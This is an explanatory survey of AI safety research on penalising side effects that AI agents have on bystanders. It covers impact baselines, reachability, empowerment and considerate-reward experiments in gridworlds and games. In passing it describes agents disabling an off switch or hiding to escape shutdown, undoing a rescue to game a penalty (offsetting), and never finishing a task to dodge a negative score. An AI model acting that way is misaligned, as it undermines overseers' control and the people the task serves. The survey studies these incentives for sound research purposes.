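# Avoiding side effects on other agents and people sharing the environment

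## What it means to have a side effect on someone else

In research on artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes although its stated objective neither asks for that change nor forbids it. For example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water that stands on the shortest path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used this example to describe a general fault in how people write objectives. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives everything else a weight of zero, so a system that pursues it may do great damage for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and no designer will think of every possible harm.

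Amodei and colleagues added that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's name for harms that fall on people who had no part in a decision. If everyone likes a side effect, nobody has a reason to prevent it. The vase matters because someone owns it or was going to put flowers in it. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee kills the customers who stand between it and the purchase. In a version that Scientific American published, the robot also has an incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) repeats Russell's example and narrows the definition of a negative side effect to fit it, counting only those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents.

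Most cases are milder than the coffee shop. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but soaks people beside the road by driving fast through a puddle, which is the best plan if only travel time counts. The paper also reports that a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, having mistaken it for dust. Both machines were doing legitimate jobs with incomplete models of the world. Some side effects can't be avoided without a tradeoff. If every road to the destination has puddles, someone has to decide how much delay to accept to keep pedestrians dry.

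The car here is the acting agent, the AI system whose behaviour the designer is trying to get right. The passenger is the user, the person the car works for. The pedestrian is a bystander, someone the car affects but doesn't work for.

### Rewards, values and the impact penalty

Most proposals for preventing side effects use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns from a numerical score. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where a robot is and whether a vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to a new state that may depend partly on chance. The reward is the number the agent receives for that step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

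A value function gives, for each state, the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards under some policy. Later rewards usually count for less. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9. A state three steps from the goal then has a value of about 0.73, a state ten steps away about 0.35, and a state from which the goal can't be reached has a value of 0. A value function is always specific to one agent, so the state with the broken vase may be worth as much as before to the robot but much less to the person with the flowers.

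An impact penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts from the acting agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d is a measure of deviation, the baseline is the state of affairs against which to measure it, and β sets how heavily deviation counts. They prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because some tasks require irreversible changes. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much someone wanted it. With a penalty of 5 per breakage, a short cut that saves 1 unit of reward does not justify a vase, while an omelette worth 20 justifies two eggs.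 The weight β therefore does all the work of separating intended damage from unintended damage, and this is a weakness too, since a valuable enough task will pay for any number of vases.

The measure d matters as much as the weight. One obvious choice, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

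### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for departing from this baseline would resist every change, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, who will eat it if it arrives. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Under a starting-state penalty, it still takes the sushi off the belt and deprives the diner of the meal, because eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state.

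The inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start. The diner would have eaten in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline has a different fault when the task is a rescue. Suppose a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can therefore score best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

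The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and undoing a rescue doesn't reduce the penalty. But delayed harm can go unpenalized. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the break too. The usual fix is to simulate both branches forward, with the agent idle in each, and compare the later outcomes.

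A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, can still leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. One step later, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends a baseline of inaction from the start, although Krakovna and Orseau had favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018 and neither is safe in general.

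What counts as "doing nothing" can also be unclear. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. The default outcome also may not be good for anyone. In the 2020 account, the baseline is what would happen anyway, and it is used to filter out harm that the agent did not cause. The agent therefore receives no penalty for failing to save a bystander it could have saved.

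When other people are present, each baseline involves an assumption about them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline. In its interpretation, choosing the starting-state baseline means trusting how the world was first arranged, and choosing the inaction baseline means trusting the processes already under way. The stepwise baseline allows for processes that keep readjusting to what the agent does, such as people reacting to a robot.

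### Whose abilities the penalty measures

The best-known penalties measure what the acting agent could still do. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper, averages how much harder each possible state has become for the agent to reach, compared with the baseline, and counts gains as zero. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, takes a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them. It penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that hides to escape shutdown has gained ability. The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues rewards the agent for remaining able to reach randomly drawn goals. Its full version does so only to the extent that those goals would have been reachable by default. Each formula uses the agent's own value function, which is practical because the agent can estimate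 its own abilities without a model of anybody else. In small gridworlds, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Measuring only the agent's abilities can also protect other people, since nobody can use a broken vase, and an agent that protects its own ability to use the vase protects theirs as well.

That reasoning holds only if the others can do roughly what the agent can. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a tall agent that has finished using the salt in a shared kitchen. An agent with no concern for the future does not put the salt back. An agent penalized for reducing its own ability to cook later does put it back, but it may use the top shelf, which is as convenient as any other for someone of its height. The next cook is shorter and needs longer to get the salt down, but the penalty doesn't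 count this delay because it measures only the effect on the agent itself.

To fix this, they replace the acting agent's value function in the formula with those of the other agents. In their simulated kitchen, this gets the salt onto a shelf the shorter cook can easily reach. A number they call the caring coefficient sets how much the other agents' values count. They also show that, without discounting, the basic future-task reward is a special case of theirs in which every future user of the kitchen is the acting agent again. The agent now has to estimate what other people value and can do, and a bad estimate can make its attempts to be considerate useless or harmful.

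### Empowerment

One way to reduce that need is to measure how much influence people have without asking what they would use it for. The standard measure is empowerment. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a general account of what animals and robots might seek when they have no particular goal. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the states it later perceives, over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

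*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that, in a world without chance, an agent's empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes it can bring about. A person who can choose with certainty among four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With eight outcomes, the person has 3 bits, and with a single outcome that happens whatever they do, 0. Two buttons with the same effect count as one. If four buttons each trigger one of four outcomes purely at random, the person again has 0 bits, because the choice of button doesn't affect the result.

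Because of the maximum, empowerment measures potential and does not depend on what the person actually does. Some later work drops the maximum and computes the mutual information under people's actual behaviour, calling the result effective empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to define the disempowerment of bystanders. Reachability measures can miss this loss when a state stays reachable but the bystander's own actions no longer determine whether it occurs.

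Empowerment in bits is a poor measure of how important an agent's options are. Amodei and colleagues considered the measure for a different purpose, penalising the acting agent's own empowerment so that the agent would not, for instance, carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. They noted that a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A naive penalty could also give the agent a reason to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

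Bits also fail to measure importance when the aim is to give people more influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a person's ability to attain their goals sets a minimum for their empowerment, but that high empowerment does not guarantee they can attain their goals. A lamp with 256 colours provides 8 bits of empowerment and a door that someone can open or leave shut provides 1, but only the door helps a person who wants to leave the room. An assistant that maximises empowerment could therefore install the lamp rather than the door.

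### Welfare, options and minds

A penalty for side effects on other people can protect their welfare, meaning how well things go for them by their own standards. It can protect their future options, meaning the outcomes they could still bring about, whatever they turn out to want. Or it can protect their beliefs and preferences from changes they did not ask for.

An action can affect someone's welfare, options and beliefs separately. Yang and colleagues imagine a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. A colleague who needs no room this month is no worse off, but has lost the option of calling a meeting. If the assistant had instead moved that colleague's own meeting to an equally good room without telling them, their welfare and options might be unaffected, but they would have a false belief about where to go. An unrequested change like this in what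 someone knows or believes is an epistemic side effect.

Changes in preferences raise a harder problem for the formulas above, because a value function takes someone's rewards as given. If an assistant changes what its user wants, which researchers call an induced preference shift, the user has one value function before the change and another after it. The same outcome may be a loss under the first and a gain under the second, and the general penalty formula doesn't specify which one to use.

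Most evidence on how well these protections work comes from simulated worlds. Simulations can show what a formula makes an agent do when the designer controls every rule, but they show little about how often the same situation arises outside them. The discussion below starts with simulations, then covers philosophical argument and formal theory, whose conclusions are only as sound as their assumptions. It then covers experiments in which robots move and work around people, observations of self-driving cars and delivery robots in public, studies of how AI use changes what people believe and want, and tests and incidents in which language-model agents affected third parties.

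## Simulation tests of penalties that count other agents' rewards

A considerate penalty is a penalty or added reward that depends on how well other agents can do after the acting agent acts. To calculate it, the designer must estimate how valuable each outcome is to the other agents, whose rewards the acting agent usually can't observe. One simple substitute for their rewards is the acting agent's own reward. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that estimates the value of another agent's situation by calculating how valuable that situation would be to itself.

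### Swapping places

Their method, Empathic DQN, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. Empathic DQN trains two of these networks. The first learns from the agent's own reward in the usual way. To train the second, the program takes the state the agent has just reached, swaps the positions of the agent and the other, and feeds the altered state to the first network. The output stands in for the other agent's value. The second network then learns the weighted average

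β × own value + (1 − β) × value with places swapped

and the agent takes whichever action scores highest. Bussmann and colleagues call β the selfishness. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it pursues only its estimate of the other's reward.

In Bussmann and colleagues' first gridworld, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 for each step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the room. Since the cat is the only danger, a selfish robot benefits from harming it. As the researchers lowered β, making the robot less selfish, it harmed the cat less often. It also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, though the less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

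In the second gridworld, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1 to that collector, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4, but if the two split them five and four, they earn a combined 7.4. The most equal division came at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot ended up with less than the human.

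Both gridworlds suit the method, because the cat and the human lose roughly what the robot would lose in their place. In other settings, their rewards may differ. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall, which is of no use to a cat. The swap also relied on hand-written code and on information a real robot would lack, because the program used the cat's position even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

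In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Empathic DQN in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's task reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −0.01 per step, regardless of what happens to the person trapped in a vat. Empathic DQN did well when the occupied vat was close to the shortest route to the goal, but poorly when the rescue required a detour. It also smashed empty vats that were in the way.

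### A reward for what the agent leaves behind

*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, uses the others' own value functions instead of swapping places. The acting agent works alone until it finishes. Other agents then enter the environment and follow fixed policies. The acting agent's reward is

- α₁ × r₁ for every step before the last
- α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F(final state) for the last step

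Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for the step and γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the earlier example). The caring coefficient α₁ applies to the agent's own reward, and α₂ applies to everyone else's. If α₂ is 0, the agent is indifferent to how the state it leaves behind affects others.

F scores the final state from the others' point of view. Its input is a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The list can represent several people, several guesses about one person, or a mixture. The paper gives three versions of F:

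- **Expected value:** the sum of P(V) × V(final state) over the list.
- **Worst case:** the lowest V(final state) of any V whose probability is above zero.
- **Penalty for losses only:** the sum of P(V) × min(V(final state), V(starting state)).

The first two versions reward the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. The third gives no credit for improvements because it counts the smaller of what a person could expect at the start and at the end. If those values are 10 and 14, it counts 10, and if they are 10 and 6, it counts 6. The minimum applies to each value function separately, so a gain for one person can't make up for a loss to another. A gain can still hide a loss to the same person. In a 2021 preprint of the work, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the best policy might do some harm and then just enough good to cancel it. The third version uses the starting-state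 baseline, but the agent has less reason to interfere with other people's changes here because the others do nothing while it works.

### Four tasks in a kitchen

The main comparison uses the expected-value version with both coefficients set to 1. Each step gives an agent a reward of −1. The alternatives are an agent with no added reward and one that follows the future-task idea of Krakovna and colleagues, which treats the next cook as if it were the acting agent. The table gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next cook, compared with what each would have needed from the starting state without considering anyone else.

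| Task | No added reward | Next cook treated as the acting agent | Next cook's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, an agent with no added reward leaves the fridge open, and the remaining food spoils. Under both alternatives, the agent takes a step to close it, because the two cooks have the same abilities. Salt is the case with the tall agent and the high shelf. In Cookies, the acting agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which takes one step and saves the next cook two.

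In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for most cooks, but a cook with an allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. Suppose that each meal takes 10 steps and that a cook who can't finish scores −50. (These two numbers are invented for the example.) If the next cook has an allergy, the totals for the acting agent are:

- **Leave the mess:** −10 − 50 = −60
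- **Clean:** −11 − 50 = −61
- **Disinfect:** −12 − 10 = −22

The considerate agent therefore disinfects. An agent that assumes the next cook is a copy of itself, with no allergy, scores cleaning at −11 − 10 = −21, which is higher than the −22 for disinfecting. It therefore only cleans, which saves it one step but leaves the next cook unable to make a meal.

The versions of F treat uncertainty differently. With the same numbers and a probability p that the next cook has an allergy, the expected-value version scores cleaning at −21 − 40p, so the agent disinfects only if p is above 1 in 40. Under the worst-case version, it disinfects whenever p is above zero. The losses-only version would give the same answer as the expected-value version in Peanut if the kitchen started out clean. In Cookies, it would leave the oven off, because the agent would get no reward for the saving to the next cook.

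### How much weight, and for whom

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the effect of raising α₂, the weight on others' rewards, in a small world modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents, one after the other, must each use a hammer to make a box from wood in a locked factory, and there is only one key. When α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can't make its box. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returns the key, with little or no loss of reward. As α₂ rises further, the first agent brings extra wood to the factory for the second, although leaving the wood there lowers its own reward by an extra 12. The second agent could have done the same work for a loss of no more than 12, so the average reward of the two falls.

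This decline follows from the formula. With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the agent maximises the sum of the two agents' rewards. Raising α₂ above 1 can only lower that sum or leave it unchanged. The experiment shows how the agent behaves when α₂ is too large, but it doesn't help a designer choose α₂ for people whose rewards have no common scale.

The doll experiment varies the version of F and keeps the weights fixed, with α₂ at 10. Six agents enter a room from different places, one at a time, and each wants to play with the same doll. The first agent has to decide where to leave the doll.

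- Under expected value, it leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents.
- Under the worst case, it makes the longest distance as short as possible.
- Under the losses-only version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.
- If it treats the others as copies of itself, it leaves the doll at its own entrance.
- With no added reward, it takes the doll away.

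The first three placements differ, but each is considerate by some standard. A designer who adopts the general formula still has to choose among helping most people, helping the person worst off and leaving things alone.

A designer can also give each agent its own coefficient. The term α₂ × F then becomes a sum over the other agents, with agent i's expected value multiplied by αᵢ. In the experiment, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Each step reduces reward by 1, and agent 2 loses 20 when someone walks through the garden. The acting agent gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If agent 2's coefficient is 0, the acting agent walks through the garden. If it is 1, the acting agent walks around the garden. If it is 10, the acting agent gives up 50 in reward to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer path.

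At a weight of 1, keeping agent 3 out of the garden is worth 20, which is too little to justify building the fence. At a weight of 10, it is worth 200, which is enough. Building the fence becomes worthwhile at a weight somewhat above 2.5, once agent 3's extra steps are included. A penalty meant to protect bystanders has therefore led the acting agent to restrict one bystander, without consulting it, for the sake of another, because the designer gave the second a larger weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could set the coefficients so that the agent deliberately makes others worse off.

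### The incentive never to finish

Because the agent receives F only on its last step, it can avoid a negative F by never finishing. Suppose an agent earns 0 per step, and the best state it could leave would give the next person a value of −10. The agent would score −10 if it finished and 0 if it wandered forever, so it wanders. With discounting, even delaying the last step improves its score, because a later penalty counts for less.

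Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the incentive disappears if there is no discounting (γ = 1), every step carries a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. Every optimal policy for the expected-value version then finishes with probability 1. The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal policy might never finish from some state, it would risk an endless run of negative rewards, so its value from that state would be minus infinity. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite value from every state, so it would be better.

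These conditions are easy to break. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of −1 per step adds up to only −100 over an infinite future, so an agent that faces a final score of −150 does better by never finishing. This problem could not arise in the experiments where agents acted one after another, because they had no discounting and gave a negative reward at every step. A robot with no final step, such as one that patrols a building, would never receive the added reward.

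### Fixed policies and known values

The two-stage setup is the most obvious simplification. The preprint says that the real world doesn't generally work this way, although a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close. The setup also means that F counts harm only if it remains at the end. An agent that keeps the only hammer all morning and puts it back before leaving gets the same score as one that returns it after five minutes.

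For agents that act at the same time, the preprint replaces the final score with a share of the others' expected reward at every step. Two agents in the box-making world now compete for the key. When α₂ is below about 0.011, the acting agent leaves with the key, and it gets a reward of −24 while the other agent gets −123. Between 0.011 and 1, it returns the key, and the rewards are −25 and −33. Above 1, it waits and lets the other agent use the key first, and the rewards are −33 and −25. Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so the first threshold is 1/90. Waiting lowers the acting agent's reward by a further 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the second threshold is 1.

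The second agent in this test follows a script. If it has its wood and hammer but no key, it goes to one storage spot and waits until the key arrives. A person might give up, look elsewhere or take the key first next time. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the formulas again as a way to respect diverse values, and the other agents still follow fixed policies.

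The formulas also need the right value functions. In most of the experiments, the researchers first trained the other agents and then gave the acting agent the exact values those agents had learned. Outside a simulation, someone would have to estimate these values. The preprint suggests observation, simulation or crowdsourcing but doesn't develop a method. In the Peanut task, one wrong belief about an allergy is enough to cause harm. A variant that counts which skills others could still start needs less information about their rewards, but the agent still has to know what each person can do.

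### Learning what others value

Later researchers tried to infer the other agent's rewards from its behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) combines the inferred rewards with the acting agent's own, using a weight that changes from moment to moment. The acting agent gives more weight to its own reward when an action leads to a state that is much better for the other agent than for itself, and more weight to the other's reward when the state is much worse for the other. This prevents an agent from letting a predator eat it, for example, because the predator would benefit. The acting agent sees everything the other does, the two take turns, and the other still has a fixed policy.

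Inferring rewards was the weak point of the Sympathy method, which *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) tested in several small games. In two of them, the acting agent could press a button to open a door for the other agent, which reduced its own reward by 1. When the researchers changed what was behind the door, the method wrongly inferred that the other agent disliked having it opened, and the acting agent opened it less often. In another game, the acting agent received a reward of 10 for harming the other. The method failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed, and the acting agent harmed it about as often as a purely selfish agent.

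EMOTE also has the acting agent imagine itself in the other agent's place, but it first alters what the other agent sees. A network makes the smallest edit to that scene that would lead the acting agent to make the same move as the other agent. If the other agent heads for red pellets and the acting agent collects green ones, the network learns to swap the colours. The acting agent then evaluates the edited scene with its own value function, which also keeps the two agents' rewards on a similar scale. In the games where the agents could harm each other, EMOTE produced less harm than the Sympathy method. It works only if each thing one agent values has a counterpart for the other, and it needs a separate network for every agent it models.

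Tong and colleagues use many random rewards, as attainable utility preservation does, instead of inferring rewards. Their agent gets a penalty for actions that make it less able to pursue these random goals, and a reward for actions that raise its estimate of how well it could pursue them from the trapped person's position. The agent can fall into a vat too, so it learns that a trapped agent can achieve very little.

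Tong and colleagues also tested the penalty and the reward separately. When the occupied vat blocked the shortest path, an agent with only its task reward freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because the vat was in its way. When the vat stood to one side, it freed nobody. With the damage penalty alone, the agent freed the person in the blocked path only 0.3% of the time, because a rescue requires smashing a vat. With both terms, it freed the person in at least 99.5% of episodes in all four layouts where someone was trapped. The damage penalty was still needed when the vats were empty, because without it the agent smashed nearly every vat that blocked its path.

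This method no longer assumes that the agent and the person have the same goals, but it still assumes that they have the same abilities. The agent would clean the kitchen in Peanut but not disinfect it, because it has never experienced an allergy. The trapped person also never moves, so the tests don't cover people who respond to what the agent does. Kong, Huang and colleagues go further toward covering such responses with LASE, a method for several learning agents that encourages cooperation through gifts while guarding against agents that would exploit it.

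### Thirty players and a commercial game

The largest test used *Honor of Kings*, a commercial video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with an AI system that already played as well as the top 1% of players, and trained it to help a human teammate. They surveyed 30 players and found that, besides winning, players wanted a high personal score, highlight moments, a part in the action and more resources.

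When Gao and colleagues added the teammate's rewards to the AI's own, the AI learned to follow the teammate around for the whole game, and its team won far less often. The AI was getting credit for what the teammate would have achieved anyway, so the researchers estimated what the teammate would achieve alongside the original AI and credited the new AI only for gains above that baseline. This is nearly the reverse of the losses-only version in *Be Considerate*, which counts harm and gives no credit for help.

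With the new AI, the 15 stronger players' average personal score rose from 8.86 to 10.28, and the 15 weaker players' from 7.44 to 9.1. Results on all the other personal goals improved too. The win rate fell from 52% to 46.7% for the stronger group and from 34% to 30% for the weaker one. Each group played only 300 matches, so drops of that size could be due to chance, but a small drop also appeared in simulations with 10,000 games per AI. Most participants still preferred the new AI as a teammate.

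These players were real people who could react to the AI, although it had trained with a fixed model of a human player. They were also its teammates, and the researchers had asked about their goals beforehand, so the test provides little evidence about effects on bystanders. The only others on the map were the five opponents the AI was tasked with defeating.

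## Simulation tests of protecting people whose goals are unknown

A considerate penalty requires an estimate of how much other people value each outcome. An agent doesn't need that estimate if it protects people's options and lets them choose among them. It still needs to know something about those people, such as which rooms they can enter or what actions they can take.

### Skills that others can still start

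Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues adapted their reward to count skills instead of values. Each skill has an initiation set, the set of states from which someone can start it. A person can start collecting a package from a locked mail room, for example, only in states where they can reach the key. The acting agent's reward keeps its earlier form, with α₂ as the weight on others, but a new score replaces F on the last step:

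S(final state) = Σ P(I) × [1 if the final state is in I, 0 if not]

The sum runs over the initiation sets I, and P(I) is the probability that someone will next attempt the skill whose initiation set is I. If all the skills are equally likely, S is the fraction of them that someone could still start.

In the test, the acting agent uses the only key to collect a package and must then leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents may want packages later. Two of them can enter Room 1, which is the closest place to leave the key, four can enter Room 2, and all five can use the common area, which is far away. Each step reduces the acting agent's reward by 1. The agent leaves the key in Room 1 when α₂ is 1, in Room 2 when α₂ is 5, and in the common area when α₂ is 25.

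The coefficient determines how much inconvenience the agent will accept to increase S. Moving the key from Room 2 to the common area raises S from 0.8 to 1. Without discounting, this increase adds 1 unit of reward at a coefficient of 5 and 5 units at a coefficient of 25, and only the 5-unit gain outweighs the extra walking.

This reward doesn't require knowing anyone's preferences, but someone has to list the skills, and the reward doesn't protect any skill left off the list. It also counts a skill in full as long as a person can start it, no matter how long it will then take them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give a variant that weights each skill by its value to the person, but this requires knowing those values.

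### Plans that keep other people's goals achievable

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to classical planning, in which a program searches a known model of the world for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The model describes each state as a list of true facts, which actions add to or delete from. A planner that only minimized the number of facts it changed unasked would treat a moved cup and a locked exit alike.

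Klassen and colleagues therefore count the goals that a plan makes unachievable for other agents. A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have achieved some goal from the starting state but can't once the plan is finished. The designer lists possible goals for each agent and gives each goal a weight, and a plan's score is the total weight of the goals it makes unachievable. If the weights are the probabilities that someone will want each goal next, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to block whoever acts next. The weights can also express how important it is that a goal stays achievable, even if nobody is expected to choose it. To find the best plan, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into one that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve.

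In one example, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter those squares. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. With each goal weighted 1, that plan scores 3 for the three goals it blocks. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and if it chooses them well, it blocks only the beaver's goal of reaching the wood.

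The raccoon can still reach the fountain under the better plan, but not by the route it would have taken. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect, meaning that another agent's existing plan no longer works. The better plan scores 2 on this count, which is stricter because it includes cases where agents can still reach their goals another way as well as cases where they can't reach them at all.

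Like the kitchen experiments, this method assumes that the acting agent finishes before anyone else starts. A goal that has become ten times harder to reach still counts as achievable. The method also checks each agent's goals separately, so if two people each need the last screwdriver, a plan that leaves it on the table counts as protecting both, even though only one can take it.

### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

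Empowerment needs no list of skills or goals, because it measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens. Most researchers who have tested it wanted an assistant that helps its user, which is a more ambitious aim than leaving bystanders unharmed. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", give the assistant

total reward = task reward + c × the person's estimated empowerment

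where c is a weight. They illustrate it with a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person to fit through, and two others lead to the same place. Opening every door gives the person no more empowerment than opening one of those two and the remaining door.

The main comparison was between an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment and one that inferred the person's goal from their movements and helped them reach it. In a gridworld, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks. Goal inference always succeeded when it had only two candidate goals and one was correct, and the person needed an average of 2.6 steps. It succeeded 55% of the time when the true goal was missing from the candidates, and 50% of the time when every square was a candidate. The assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but the person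 needed an average of 4.8 steps. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where they wanted to go.

In this small world, Du and colleagues could estimate empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. For the video game Lunar Lander, a harder task, they used a substitute that took less computation and measured how widely the end positions of ten random sequences varied. The player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people played with a software copilot that could alter their commands but wasn't given the flags' positions. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received the empowerment reward.

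The players said that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the lander higher (4.7 versus 3.6 out of 7), but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some comments suggest they gained stability but lost some control of the side thrusters. The person and the copilot steer the same craft, so the estimate can't separate the person's influence from the copilot's. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have reduced the number of places the lander could still reach.

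### Measuring choice by observation

To estimate empowerment as Du and colleagues did, an assistant needs a simulator in which it can try out the person's actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for measures that a helper could learn by watching another agent, which they call the leader. They tested three:

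- **Discrete choice:** the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- **Entropic choice:** the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is highest when many states are equally likely.
- **Immediate choice:** the entropy of the leader's next action.

If the leader could end up in any of four states with equal probability, its discrete choice is 4 and its entropic choice is 2 bits. If one state instead has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, discrete choice is still 4, but entropic choice falls to about 0.24 bits.

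Entropic choice equals the empowerment computed from the leader's actual behaviour only in a deterministic environment. Otherwise, it also includes variety that the leader didn't cause, so a person pushed about at random by the wind can score highly. Immediate choice partly measures indecision, so someone who clearly prefers one of four doors scores lower than someone who doesn't mind which they take, although both have the same doors available.

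In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch to hold a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few moves in a dead end. With a longer horizon and more weight on later steps, the helper stayed out of the way. AvE was also sensitive to the horizon. Of the horizons from 1 to 12 steps, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so only a 2-step horizon worked in both tests.

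The simplest measure, the leader's immediate choice, did well in a larger game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. A helper rewarded only for that choice earned the leader about as much as a helper trained on the leader's own reward. A leader waiting beside an apple for a partner has little choice about what to do next, so the first helper had a reason to join it. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy in this game, so the result doesn't show how well a helper would do if it had to estimate choice by observation.

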